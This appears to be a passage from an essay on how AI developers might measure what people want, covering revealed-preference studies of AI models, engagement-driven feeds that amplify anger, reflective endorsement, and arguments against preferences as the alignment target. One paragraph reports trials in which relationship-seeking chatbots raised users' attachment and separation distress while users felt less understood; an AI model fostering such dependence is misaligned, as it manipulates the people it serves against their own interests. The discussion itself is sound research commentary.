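Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones. The researchers also recorded what the models did with no task, much like a free-operant assessment. When free to choose a topic, the models wrote mostly contemplative essays. They also nearly always chose questions designed to draw out such writing over questions that real people had asked. The two measures agreed, but the researchers had built those questions from the models' own free writing. When the models had internet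 and programming tools, their activities differed much more. In Tagliabue and Dung (2025), *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, models' stated interests also matched their choices among rooms of letters, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others. These studies show how models choose in particular settings, and Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that the same ranking may not hold in another.

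### When people work for things they don't want

A smoker may walk a mile in the rain for cigarettes while wishing they had never started. Cigarettes would pass a reinforcer assessment, and a progressive-ratio test would probably show that they were very effective reinforcers. Both results would be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the smoker values smoking. The main limit on what AI developers can borrow from preference assessment is that it can show that a preference is strong, but not that the person is glad to have it.

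In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who refills it may be giving the guest what they enjoy, or making it harder for them to stop. Refilling a salad bowl would probably be safe. They argue that online platforms, like a host who assumes an empty bowl means the guest wants more chips, make a mistake when they treat engagement, such as clicks and time spent, as a measure of what users want. This can happen even if a platform cares only about its users' welfare.

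In their model, each user has two decision-makers. The impulsive one moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The thoughtful one plans ahead, but can end the session only when the impulsive one isn't in control. Let *q* be the chance that the thoughtful one still wants more after each item, and *p* the chance that the impulsive one takes over. The user then sees an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items they want, followed by an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) they don't.

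Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 points, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and every item costs 1 point of time.

| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile (*q* = 0.875, *p* = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Very hard to stop (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

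A platform that measures only session length can't tell the second row from the third, although the user is much better off in the second. In the last row, a user who foresees the loss won't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that only the thoughtful side's wishes count.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with what people said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated each tweet by whether they wanted to see others like it.

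Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but users hardly preferred the tweets it selected. They rated them only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The selected tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger.

AI companions may produce a similar gap. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomized trials of chatbots that varied in how strongly they sought a social or emotional bond. Relationship-seeking chatbots increased people's demand for future companionship and their distress at separation, even though people felt less understood. The effect had limits, since people resisted the chatbots that most strongly sought a relationship. A company that counted return visits could still mistake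 growing attachment for growing satisfaction.

### Behavior or reflection

Developers need to look at people's behavior as well as ask what they value, because what people say can be polite, flattering to themselves or mistaken. Dorothy, for example, never mentioned puzzles, yet one turned out to be among her favorites. A man may say he wants serious documentaries and be bored by every one he watches. Behavior can correct such mistakes. It is also often the only evidence available from people with little or no speech, so a standard that required a reasoned statement would leave them out.

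Overruling behavior can be condescending too. If a woman watches game shows every evening, someone who decides that she doesn't "really" want them may just dislike game shows. The best behavioral criteria handle the smoking example by using choices people make away from temptation. In Kleinberg's model, the thoughtful side decides whether to open the app. Setting a time limit, paying to remove a feed or returning after a break may therefore be better evidence of what someone wants than watching a tenth video in a row. Milli and colleagues cite work on recommender systems that uses return visits in this way, though the companion trials show that people can also return because they are attached.

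The best argument for reflective endorsement is that no amount of behavior can settle which choices a person stands by, as Armstrong and Mindermann's work implies. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes on Monday and nicotine gum on Tuesday, and may well spend more on the cigarettes. If we treat the gum as better evidence of what the smoker wants, we do so because the smoker, thinking clearly, would agree that it is.

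However, a survey question isn't enough to make people reflect. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but nearly all the reduction in political hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half picked by the algorithm, so a larger selection might have given a different result. Still, a person can sincerely say yes to a tweet mocking their opponents and, with more thought, wish they saw fewer such tweets.

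*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the problem more general. People have preferences at several levels, from what to click now to what kind of life to lead, and it is unclear which should take priority. The most abstract level shouldn't always take priority, because someone's plan to become a doctor may be their parents' idea, and their daily misery in medical school may be the better guide. It seems reasonable to give a person's considered judgments more weight when they can make them freely and with the relevant facts, and to ask again if their behavior keeps conflicting with those judgments. If someone can't explain their choices, people who know them would have to consider their long-term interests along with what they choose and any signs of distress.

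### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the basis of alignment, whether a system tries to satisfy one person's preferences or a combination of everyone's. A preference often comes from deeper values and reasons, which a ranking doesn't record. Two people may both prefer a frank answer to a gentle one, one because she values honesty and the other because he is in a hurry. Their choices so far are identical, but they would want different things from a longer answer. Some values may also be impossible to put on a single scale, as when someone has to choose between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad.

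They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We already expect this of professionals. A doctor shouldn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold just because the patient wants them, would pay for them and would be satisfied afterwards. The doctor also has duties to other people, such as future patients who may face resistant bacteria, and even a perfect measure of this patient's preferences would leave them out.

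This is a strong objection to using preferences as the only target, but preferences can still play a large role as evidence. Good doctors ask their patients what matters to them, and an assistant's role would surely include helping people get many of the things they want. People would also have to decide what the standards should be, and some would have more power in the negotiation than others. Developers would still have to ask people questions, such as when an assistant should refuse a request, and the answers could depend on the wording, the alternatives and who was asked.
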